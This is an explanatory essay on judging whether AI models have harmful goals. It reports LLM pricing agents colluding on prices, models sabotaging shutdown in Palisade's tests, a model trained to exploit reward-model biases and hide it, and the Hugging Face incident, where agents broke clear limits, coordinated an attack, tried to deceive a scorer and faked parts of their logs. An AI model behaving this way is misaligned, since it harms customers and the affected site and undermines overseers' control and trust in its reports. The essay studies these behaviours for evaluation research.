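Lee's figures show why a seller that cares only about profit might keep its price high. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 in that round, a gain of 0.14. But if the others respond and the market falls to the competitive price, each seller earns only 0.08 a round, 0.12 less than before. After two rounds at the competitive price, the seller that cut first has lost more than it gained.

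Fish and colleagues found that the agents' notes about price wars and undercutting affected their prices. They rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, while notes about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price up or down, especially under the instructions that led to the highest prices.

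A model with a goal of high prices should favour them whether it is buying or selling. Fish and colleagues also had GPT-4 agents bid against each other for an item worth the same to both. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often bid well below the item's value. Agents running the same model therefore kept prices up as sellers and down as buyers, as we would expect if they were following the instruction to maximise the user's profit.

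If profit-seeking in a particular market causes the high prices, changing the market should lower them. Garra charged the agents expected damages for overpricing, and prices under the profit-focused instructions fell close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that priced at random lowered them further, while a warning in the instructions left some overpricing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient agents raised prices by 22% and three by 36%, but four by only 11% and five by 3%.

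Competition can weaken even when the number of sellers doesn't fall. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes agents that split a multi-product market among themselves.

The model matters too. In Lee's results, four models with the same instructions in the same market behaved very differently. The GPT agents charged customers more than a monopolist would, without earning extra profit. In mixed markets, the Gemini agents pushed prices up but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which priced a few cents below them. Once a market had settled, the Gemini agents responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. That looks more like a tendency to price high than a skilled pursuit of profit, and someone buying pricing software would want to know about it. It would count as a goal if the model also found other ways to keep prices high when an obstacle appeared, but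 Lee did not test that.

Agents that can talk to each other sometimes go further and agree on prices. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in a simulated vending business run by the testing company Andon Labs. In a later simulation the agents could exchange emails, and according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. An explicit proposal is much better evidence of collusion than a high price. But breaking the deal so quickly suggests that the agent was pursuing profit more than a high price.

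Competition lawyers have long faced a similar problem with human sellers. Two petrol stations on opposite corners buy fuel at the same wholesale price and can read each other's signs, so their prices will move together even if the owners have never spoken. Parallel prices therefore don't prove a cartel. If they did, an owner who matched a neighbour's price cut would be guilty, and a court would have to order both owners to ignore each other's prices.

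Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, requires an agreement between firms. Courts infer one from parallel conduct only if there are also "plus factors", facts that would be surprising if each firm had acted alone. One example might be that a firm raised its prices while its stock went unsold. Midpage's *Dai v. SAS Institute Inc* (2025) lists a 2015 ruling about musical instruments as a precedent for this requirement.

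In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a suit against hotels that had independently licensed the same pricing software. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reads the ruling to mean that competitors do not break the law merely by each deciding to adopt similar tools. According to another firm, Arnold & Porter (2025), the federal agencies take a wider view, arguing that an invitation to act together can be enough if competitors accept it by their conduct, for instance by signing up with the same software provider.

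Criminal prosecutors have to meet a higher standard of proof. In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department discussed when algorithmic pricing becomes a crime. According to a summary on Mondaq, he believes prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors made an agreement. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

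Plus factors are facts that would be improbable without an agreement, so they have a high likelihood ratio as evidence of one. But customers can be harmed even without them. Authorities can also act on the harm without settling what caused it. According to another article on Mondaq, the Justice Department obtained a consent judgment in November 2025 that stops RealPage, a maker of pricing software, from using real-time, granular pricing data. Restricting the data doesn't require a finding about the software's goals.

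### People behind the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site open only to AI agents, launched in late January 2026. Within days, agents on the site appeared to have founded a religion, invented a private language and written manifestos against humanity. Many people read the manifestos as the agents' own views.

But each agent on the site works from files written by a person. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that these files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and warns that harmful posts do not necessarily reflect the agent's own intent. An operator can also use them to ask for restraint. One agent in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) has rules to avoid controversial positions and to do nothing when in doubt.

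People could even post under an agent's name, because the site had left its database open. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites one investigation that discovered this and another that traced the claimed 1.5 million agents to roughly 17,000 human accounts.

Li tried to separate human influence from the agents' own activity by looking at when the agents posted. The data covered two weeks, 55,932 agents and 226,938 posts. The agents run on a schedule, reading the site every four hours or more and deciding whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person prompting it would make those intervals less regular.

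Li therefore scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give one above 1. Li classed agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

The method requires at least five posts per agent, and only 9,838 agents had that many. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. The autonomous group was about 1,500 agents, less than 3% of all the agents in the data.

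Li traced six themes that had attracted attention outside the site and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Three, including the religion and claims of consciousness, began with agents that posted irregularly. The first author of anti-human posts scored 0.88, in the mixed range. After a shutdown that forced operators to renew their agents' access, anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of all posts. Li takes the drop as strong evidence that the theme had depended on people.

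The timing score is least helpful for the anti-human posts. If an agent wakes every four hours and, without prompting, posts at random on a fraction p of those occasions, its expected score is about √(1 − p). An agent that posted three times out of four would score 0.5, on the edge of the autonomous class. One that posted slightly more than one time in five would score 0.88, the same as the first anti-human author. Scores well above 1 are harder to explain by random skipping. Regular posting does not prove autonomy either, since an operator can write hostile views into an agent's files and leave it to post on schedule.

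Li had no posts of known origin, and content and ownership did not match the timing classes. The shutdown is therefore the main check on the method, but Li's account of it is inconsistent. Li says in one passage that the human-influenced agents came back first, and in another that the scheduled agents resumed before their operators returned. Li also calls it a 44-hour shutdown, although the stated start and end times are almost 68 hours apart. All six themes declined after the restart, so some of the fall in anti-human posts may reflect fading novelty.

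Other researchers have interpreted the site differently. *Agents in the Wild* describes governance, economies and organised religion as developing spontaneously among the agents, but also finds 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) treats the site as an emerging community of learners who post alongside their ordinary work. Such interpretations depend on agents having written the posts, which few studies could verify. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it did not check whether every account was non-human.

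The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports a study by researchers in Maryland and Abu Dhabi, which found that agents hardly changed what they wrote after reading or answering one another. An agent's posts seemed to come from its underlying model or its initial instructions. Agents could still have written some posts that no person prompted, but the finding is evidence against the idea that they had talked each other into hostility.

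Given Li's evidence, we cannot infer directly from the manifestos that the models have a hostile goal, but the evidence does not prove that people wrote them. A better test would give the same model different files. If operators are the source of the hostility, it should disappear when the file changes, and the hostile posts should stop when their operators lose interest. If the model has a hostile goal, hostility would appear even in agents whose files had nothing to do with the subject.

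### Better stories that resemble one another

AI can also reduce variety across a society while improving each person's work. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers rated the stories by people who could get up to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) than those written alone. The less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI help were more similar to one another.

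The stories could become this similar even if the model had no goal of steering people towards the same thoughts, though a critic who saw only the stories might suspect that it did. Suppose many writers each pick a plot at random from the same 50, so that any two stories have a 2% chance of sharing one. Now suppose they all consult a model that always suggests the same plot, and half take the suggestion while the rest still pick at random. About 51% of the stories will use that plot, and the chance that two stories share a plot rises to 26.5%.

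If only one writer had consulted the model, her story would still have had a 2% chance of matching any other, because everyone else would have chosen at random. Using the suggestion would not have reduced variety, and it may well have improved her story. Variety falls only when many writers receive the same advice. A test that scored stories one at a time would detect any improvement but not the loss of variety.

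The choice of model can still matter. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) compared essays people wrote with a basic language model to essays they wrote with a version trained on human feedback. Only the feedback-trained version made the essays less varied. The training probably narrowed the range of the model's suggestions, perhaps because it rewarded the kinds of answers people tend to like.

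If narrow suggestions are making writing less varied, giving different writers different suggestions should restore much of the variety. A writer who asks for an unusual plot should also get one. If the model had a goal of making writing uniform, it would keep steering her back to common plots in other ways, such as by criticising her unusual ones.

### Errors that have no direction

When a user asks a chatbot how it would respond to being switched off, it sometimes objects to the idea. Someone shares a screenshot, and readers conclude that the model has a goal of self-preservation. If a million people asked and only 1% of the answers were alarming, there would be 10,000 alarming answers to share.

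In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models safety questions like this. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response to one question about disconnection almost every time.

They measured this inconsistency by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Suppose a customer is owed a refund of £100. A model that always says £90 has an average squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that says £90 half the time and £110 the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

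Errors that balance out can still leave one side worse off. Suppose a company uses the inconsistent model for 1,000 refunds, and 500 are £10 too high and 500 are £10 too low. The company recovers every overpayment, but only one in five underpaid customers complains and is repaid. The other 400 lose £4,000 between them. A consumer group that saw only the final payments might accuse the model of cheating customers, although the company's way of correcting mistakes created the imbalance. Running the same claims through the model again would show this, because many of the customers it had underpaid would now get too much.

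Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually drawing at least 30 answers per question. When models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. This held even among answers to the same question, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain it. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this trend was somewhat noisy. Combining several answers reduced the inconsistency.

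The researchers predict from these trends that more capable AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their results make that prediction reasonable, but it extends well beyond the models and tasks they measured. A model can also be consistently wrong without having a bad goal. For example, the model that always says £90 may be using an old price list.

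A bad goal can also show up as variance. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which automated tests a model's code passed and compared the result with a perfect score. Suppose that in every run an agent deliberately writes code that fails one of ten tests, chosen at random. Its average score on each test is 0.9, which is 0.1 short of perfect, so squared bias accounts for 10% of its error and variance for the other 90%. By this measure its errors would look mostly random, even though it sabotaged every run.

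### When a bad goal is present as well

None of these explanations rules out a model with a bad goal. A platform's demand for engagement may explain divisive posts even if its recommender has also learned to make users predictable. A person may have written one manifesto on Moltbook while an agent wrote and posted another without prompting. Profit-seeking may be enough to raise prices in a market even if one of the agents there would keep them high at its owner's expense.

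A good rival explanation for a harm weakens the evidence for a bad goal, but it doesn't make a bad goal less likely than it seemed before the harm. An investigator might put the chance of a bad goal at 5% before she sees prices rise. If she then learns that the market would have produced the same rise anyway, Bayes' rule implies that she should return to 5%, not drop to zero. The software company would be wrong to cite her finding as evidence that its model has no bad goal.

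The rival explanation also needs evidence. "Market pressure" can be as empty an answer as "misalignment" if nobody checks whether prices fall when the pressure is removed. The explanation may also account for only part of the harm. If market pressure alone would have raised prices by 5% but they rose by 20%, something else must have caused the rest.

A capable model with a bad goal might choose ordinary-looking harms because they attract less suspicion. If so, such a harm would be about as likely with the goal as without it, and even a complete explanation of the harm would not show whether the model had a bad goal. More data on the harm would not help, so the investigator would have to test the model itself.

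## Evidence that a model has a bad goal

Evidence that a model has a bad goal is strong when innocent explanations would make that evidence unlikely. For example, a model that overcharges customers may have an outdated price list. An investigator may learn more by giving it a current list and checking whether it still overcharges than by collecting a thousand more complaints, since an outdated list would also produce those complaints.

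The table lists the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. The order is rough, since a careful comparison of two models can be stronger evidence than a careless examination of one model's internals.

| Evidence | What it counts against | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Another model behaves differently in the same setting | The setting as the whole cause | An error, a habit or a different reading of the instructions |
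| The harm follows one model version across many operators | Local causes and general trends | An error or habit of that version |
| The agent writes, before acting, that it has this aim | An honest misunderstanding | Role-play, or reasons that don't drive the action |
| The behaviour survives clear instructions and new settings | Ambiguity and pressure from the operator | A stubborn habit |
| The agent gives up its assigned task for the outcome | Eagerness to finish the task | Pressure from other agents |
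| Training records or the model's internals lead to correct predictions of new behaviour | Nearly all of these | Another goal that predicts the same behaviour |

### Changing the model and keeping the setting

The simplest experiment is to give another model the same role, instructions and tools. If it causes the same harm, the setting is probably enough to explain the harm. If it doesn't, something about the first model must contribute to the harm, but that could be an error or a habit as easily as a goal. Lee's comparison of four pricing models had this limit.

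A developer can sometimes make this comparison across thousands of customers without running an experiment, because operators rarely all switch to a new version on the same day. Suppose an airline, a bank and a phone company use the same model to answer complaints, and switch from version 1 to version 2 in March, May and July respectively. The developer measures the harm as the share of customers with a valid claim who give up on it.

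| Company | Jan–Feb | Mar–Apr | May–Jun | Jul–Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4% | 9% (version 2) | 10% (version 2) | 10% (version 2) |
| Bank | 3% | 3% | 9% (version 2) | 9% (version 2) |
| Phone company | 5% | 5% | 6% | 11% (version 2) |

In March the airline's rate rises by five points while the other two don't change. In May the bank's rate rises by six points and the others rise by one, so the bank's rises by five more than theirs. In July the phone company's rate rises by five points and the others don't change. A recession would have raised all three rates at once, and a bad manager at the airline could not have affected the bank.

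Population data like these support a conclusion about the model, because the harm appears with the new version wherever and whenever a company adopts it. They would not support it if each company had also redesigned its complaints page on the day it switched, or had switched because customers were already giving up. The developer can check by moving one company back to version 1. If the new version caused the harm, that company's rate should then fall by about five points.

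Even then, the figures are evidence that the model version is the cause, but they do little to show whether it has a bad goal. Suppose the investigator starts with a 65% probability that the cause lies outside the model, 30% that it is an error or habit of the model, and 5% that it is a bad goal. She thinks the staggered pattern had a 2% chance of appearing if the cause lay outside the model, and an 80% chance under either of the other explanations. Her probabilities become about 4%, 82% and 14%. The probability of a bad goal has nearly tripled, but an error or habit is still far more likely.

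She then gives version 2 a correct list of customers' rights and a clear instruction to tell people when their claims are valid. She expects the harm to persist 60% of the time if the model has a bad goal and 5% of the time otherwise. The probability of a bad goal rises to about 65% if the harm persists and falls to about 6% if it stops. The 6% is still slightly above her starting estimate because a model with a bad goal might obey a clear instruction.

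One real pattern that tracked model versions came from training rather than from users, but it was a harmless habit. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, from 5.1 to 5.5, kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. According to The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026), the company found that a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality had given higher scores to answers with creature metaphors, and that the habit had then spread into other training data.

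### What agents write about their reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Reading it can help distinguish a model that doesn't know a rule from one that knows the rule and breaks it, which is often impossible to do from behaviour alone.

However, a chain of thought is an incomplete record of what produced the action. It can include reasons that played no part in the model's choice and omit ones that did. A developer who rewards reasoning for looking good may also get better-looking reasoning without better behaviour. A chain of thought deserves most weight when it comes before the action, when the model was not writing for an audience, and when it correctly predicts what the agent does next. A model's answer to "Why did you do that?" deserves much less weight, because it comes after the action and is addressed to the person asking.

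### Changing the setting and keeping the model

Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after a warning to comply. A natural suspicion was that o3 had a goal of self-preservation.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda offered a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The instructions conflicted, because a model that let the machine shut down could not submit the answers the user had also asked for. The researchers built a similar test, ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions, and counted how often it complied immediately.

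| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted every response outside the 7% as resistance, including a brief look at the files or an attempt to submit the answers early, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all of the other 93% of runs. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

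The last two versions are the strongest evidence against a goal of self-preservation. A model with that goal should resist hardest when it faces replacement and should still resist after it has finished the maths, but Gemini did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under the clearer instructions, and did so again when the shutdown came after the task. Gemini's reasoning fits the same explanation, because whenever it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress.

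Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that a weak preference for staying on could still exist, since the effect of the wording would hide it. Gemini may also have doubted that the threat was real. In 89% of the runs where it resisted despite the advance instruction, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without ending it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their test, it reduced resistance less than their own wording did. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, which differed substantially in how often they resisted. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions)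 than when it came from the user. If a strong drive to survive caused the resistance, it should not depend so much on where the instruction appears.

One commenter on the re-analysis objected that the clearer instructions only masked the problem. On this view, the model still infers that shutdown would interfere with its task, but for now it gives more weight to an explicit order. Developers cannot write such an order for every harmful step that might help with a task, and longer training on difficult tasks may strengthen the reasoning behind those steps.

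Nanda replied that an agent may resist because shutdown would stop its current task, and that this is enough to explain all the results. Training may also have given models a general tendency to preserve themselves whatever the task, but he no longer considered this experiment evidence for it. The commenter doubted that the distinction between these two motives mattered, since a model that thought harder would notice that staying on helps with almost any task.

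Nanda is right about what the experiment shows, because the models did not resist shutdown once it no longer threatened their task. But the commenter has a point about the danger, because an agent that removes any obstacle to finishing its task, unless someone has forbidden that particular step, could do a lot of damage even if survival is not one of its goals. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also consider the original finding a legitimate concern, but they classify it as a risk of accidents.

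### When the behaviour costs the agent its task

Resisting shutdown helped the models finish their assigned maths, so it is weak evidence that they had any other goal. Behaviour that makes an agent fail its assigned task is stronger evidence.

Suppose that the shopping assistant with a favourite brand of kettle is scored on its total sales. The brand sells out, and the assistant tells a customer to wait a month when it could have sold her a rival kettle. Wanting a high score would not explain that advice if the assistant could tell that it was losing a sale, so the advice would then be evidence of a different goal. But if it wrongly expected the customer to come back and spend more, it may have been trying to raise its score and misjudged how to do so.

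### Looking inside the model and at its training

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a goal in a model to test whether investigators could find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have odd biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases and trained it not to admit doing so.

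The second stage left out other biases, and the model exploited those as well. It had only read about them and had never been rewarded for exploiting them. We would expect this if the model was pursuing high scores by whatever means it knew, but not if it had only learned a habit of adding chocolate to recipes.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Others found the invented documents by searching the training data.

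Those documents made the game easier than a real investigation would be, because the training data would probably not describe a goal that arose by accident. Researchers can also misread internal features. A feature that activates when a model reads about fraud may help it recognise fraud rather than commit it. To find out, researchers have to strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted.

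Similarly, training records alone can show where a behaviour came from, as they did with the goblins, without showing that it is a goal. They are most useful when investigators can use them to make a prediction and test it, such as that the model would exploit biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and search their training data. It also recommends experiments that leave out parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

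### The Hugging Face incident

METR made this proposal after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two of its researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of that behaviour.

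OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the tens of thousands of agents it launched apart, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in the main period joined.

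Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents had a different motive. Before the attack began, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the string, so most wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the string.

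The investigators had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers or the group. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

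Other agents clearly influenced who took part and what they did. Some agents handed out work, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. Newcomers often took on a share of the work with little thought about whether it would help with their own task. Peers could also hold an agent back. When one agent asked the board whether it should email a researcher for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first dropped it. The vetoing agent had itself found login details that other agents used in the attack.

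The agents had clear instructions to use only the specified weakness. Agents in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts often wrote that they were doing something unintended, and the investigators found none that had concluded the attack was allowed. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but such doubts rarely changed what agents did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none had tried.

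At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts also showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% faked small parts of it. Their written reasons were always about the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide their actions from people.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. This alone does not show that the research model was more inclined to attack, because more of the agents may have been running it. A better comparison is the share of each model's agents on the board that attacked. The investigators' main set of transcripts from the board came from 1,074 agents running the research model and 122 running Sol. If 700 agents attacked, that would be roughly 62% of the research model's agents and 29% of Sol's. This suggests a real difference between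 the models, although the agents started at different times and had different budgets.

Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, and the goal of passing their own test cannot explain that. But many of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the hidden string too early, so they had little to lose. One had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run, but agreed after other agents urged it to sacrifice itself. Another had invented one of the risky experiments and set it up for its own run, then removed it minutes before submitting because it might spoil its result. Many agents cared about helping the group, but at least some of them cared more about their own task.

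Training may partly explain the behaviour. OpenAI found that agents had begun leaving each other notes in May, during training runs in which some could not get the files they needed. The research model was trained while that message board existed. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had also trained it to promote persistence and collaboration between agents. However, the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

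The evidence does not establish that the models have a goal of attacking. Almost every agent in the sample of 100 was looking for something the attack might provide. Only about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, and the rest joined rapidly after that. The coordinator seemed to lose interest when its search found nothing useful for the test, though it may have run out of budget. An agent with a goal of attacking should be willing to attack even when the attack has no bearing on its test, and the investigators describe no such case.

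The setting alone doesn't explain the agents' behaviour either. The impossible tasks explain why agents looked for another way to pass, and the shared store explains how they met, but neither explains why agents that had recognised a limit went on to cross it. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's shutdown test, clear enough instructions ended the resistance, but here many agents broke a clear instruction and tried to hide this from the scorer. The note-passing in May had also begun on a task unrelated to hacking, when an agent could not reach a protein database file it needed.

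OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This is accurate as a description of behaviour, because the instructions had set the limits in advance. The transcripts also support the conclusion that many of the agents pursued a passing score past limits they had recognised, adapting as obstacles appeared. Those agents had a bad goal in that setting. Whether it was also a goal of the model depends on what copies of the model would do in other settings.

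To find out, someone would have to give the research model tasks it can solve and an easy way to report impossible ones, and remove the message board. If the cheating stopped, the setting was probably the main cause. If the model still cheated whenever that was easier than doing the work, it would be reasonable to attribute the goal to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

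They also could not establish whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had ruled both questions out of scope and limited the investigation to events up to 13 July. The investigators had so much material that they had to rely on AI analysts running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so their summaries may have made the agents look better than they were.

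### Suspecting a goal too readily, or too late

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in 2025 that researchers are too quick to conclude that AI models are scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They compared the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were often close to their animals and wanted them to succeed, and they read meaning into signs that may only have copied the trainer's. Summerfield and his colleagues found similar faults in AI research, including reliance on striking anecdotes, too few control conditions and a habit of describing models in terms of human wishes and beliefs.

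The shutdown experiments support their criticism, since just a few control conditions undermined the most dramatic interpretation. The Hugging Face incident is harder to dismiss, because nobody designed it to provoke an attack and it involved 700 agents, too many to be anecdotal. The criticism does apply to the quotations from the agents' reasoning, which may not be typical because AI analysts picked most of them out of very long transcripts for being interesting.

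Others reply that waiting for proof of a bad goal can cost more than a false alarm. Suppose that cutting off an agent's internet access would cost a company £1 million in lost work, and would prevent £50 million of damage if the model has a bad goal. The restriction is worth its cost once the probability of a bad goal exceeds 2%. The investigator in the complaints example started at 5%, so by her estimate the company should cut off access before it has any evidence about the model.

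This reasoning can justify almost anything if people imagine a large enough disaster. It works best for precautions that would also help if there were no bad goal. Restricting internet access limits the damage from a confused agent as well as a hostile one, but retraining a model to remove a survival drive would be wasted effort if the instructions were at fault. A researcher also needs much better evidence to publish the claim that a model has a bad goal than a company needs to restrict the model for a week.

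OpenAI had a chance to take such a precaution without first determining the agents' goals. On 27 June, ten days before it resumed the tests that led to the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on its research network. Responders traced the activity to an earlier ExploitGym run, whose agents were using the software store to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

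## What a clean test result shows about a model

The inference from tests to safety first assumes that if testers found no failures, the model behaves well. This assumption can also be wrong, because a model that fails very rarely, or only outside the tests, will usually pass them. Statisticians can calculate the highest failure rate the testers might have missed, but the calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way during tests as it would elsewhere.

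### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each use, independently of its other uses. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and the testers run 100 trials, that chance is 37%, so a clean result would be no surprise. To find how large p could be before a clean result becomes surprising, statisticians usually set the chance at 5%:

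(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

By the rule of three, 10,000 clean trials put the upper bound on a model's failure rate at 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A model that failed that often would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 10,000 trials cannot show that it is. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect test scores can hide the difference between a model that is 99.9% reliable and one that is 99.999% reliable. By the same rule, it takes 3,000 clean trials to support a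 figure of 99.9% and 300,000 to support 99.999%.

The rule means that if the failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It doesn't give a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely various rates were before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the expected rate after 10,000 clean trials is about 1 in 10,000, or 10,000 failures in 100 million uses. A developer whose earlier models rarely failed more than once in a million uses could reasonably expect far fewer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is "better to be candid than conservative", so they recommend using such knowledge openly.

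Adding bounds together can also make an estimate too cautious, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises. Suppose testers look for ten kinds of failure and run 1,000 clean trials for each. The upper bound on each failure rate is 0.3%, and the ten bounds add up to 3%, but the correct bound on the total is still 0.3%. If the ten rates did add up to 3%, the chance that all ten tests came out clean would be about one in ten trillion.

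A more common mistake is to count trials as independent when they aren't. Testers who run each of 100 prompts 100 times get 10,000 answers but have tested only 100 prompts. If a flaw appears only with certain prompts, a clean result is still compatible with the flaw affecting up to 3% of all prompts.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A single safe answer doesn't show how likely the model was to give a harmful one. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see a safe answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a harmful answer, called the elicitation probability, for each prompt in a small test. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

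Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n,

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−d)

where C and d are constants that they estimated from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a fall of a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 10^(−2.25), or about 0.6%, and one in 100,000 will reach about 2%. A developer could make this forecast from 1,000 prompts even if a single attempt at each had produced no harmful answer.

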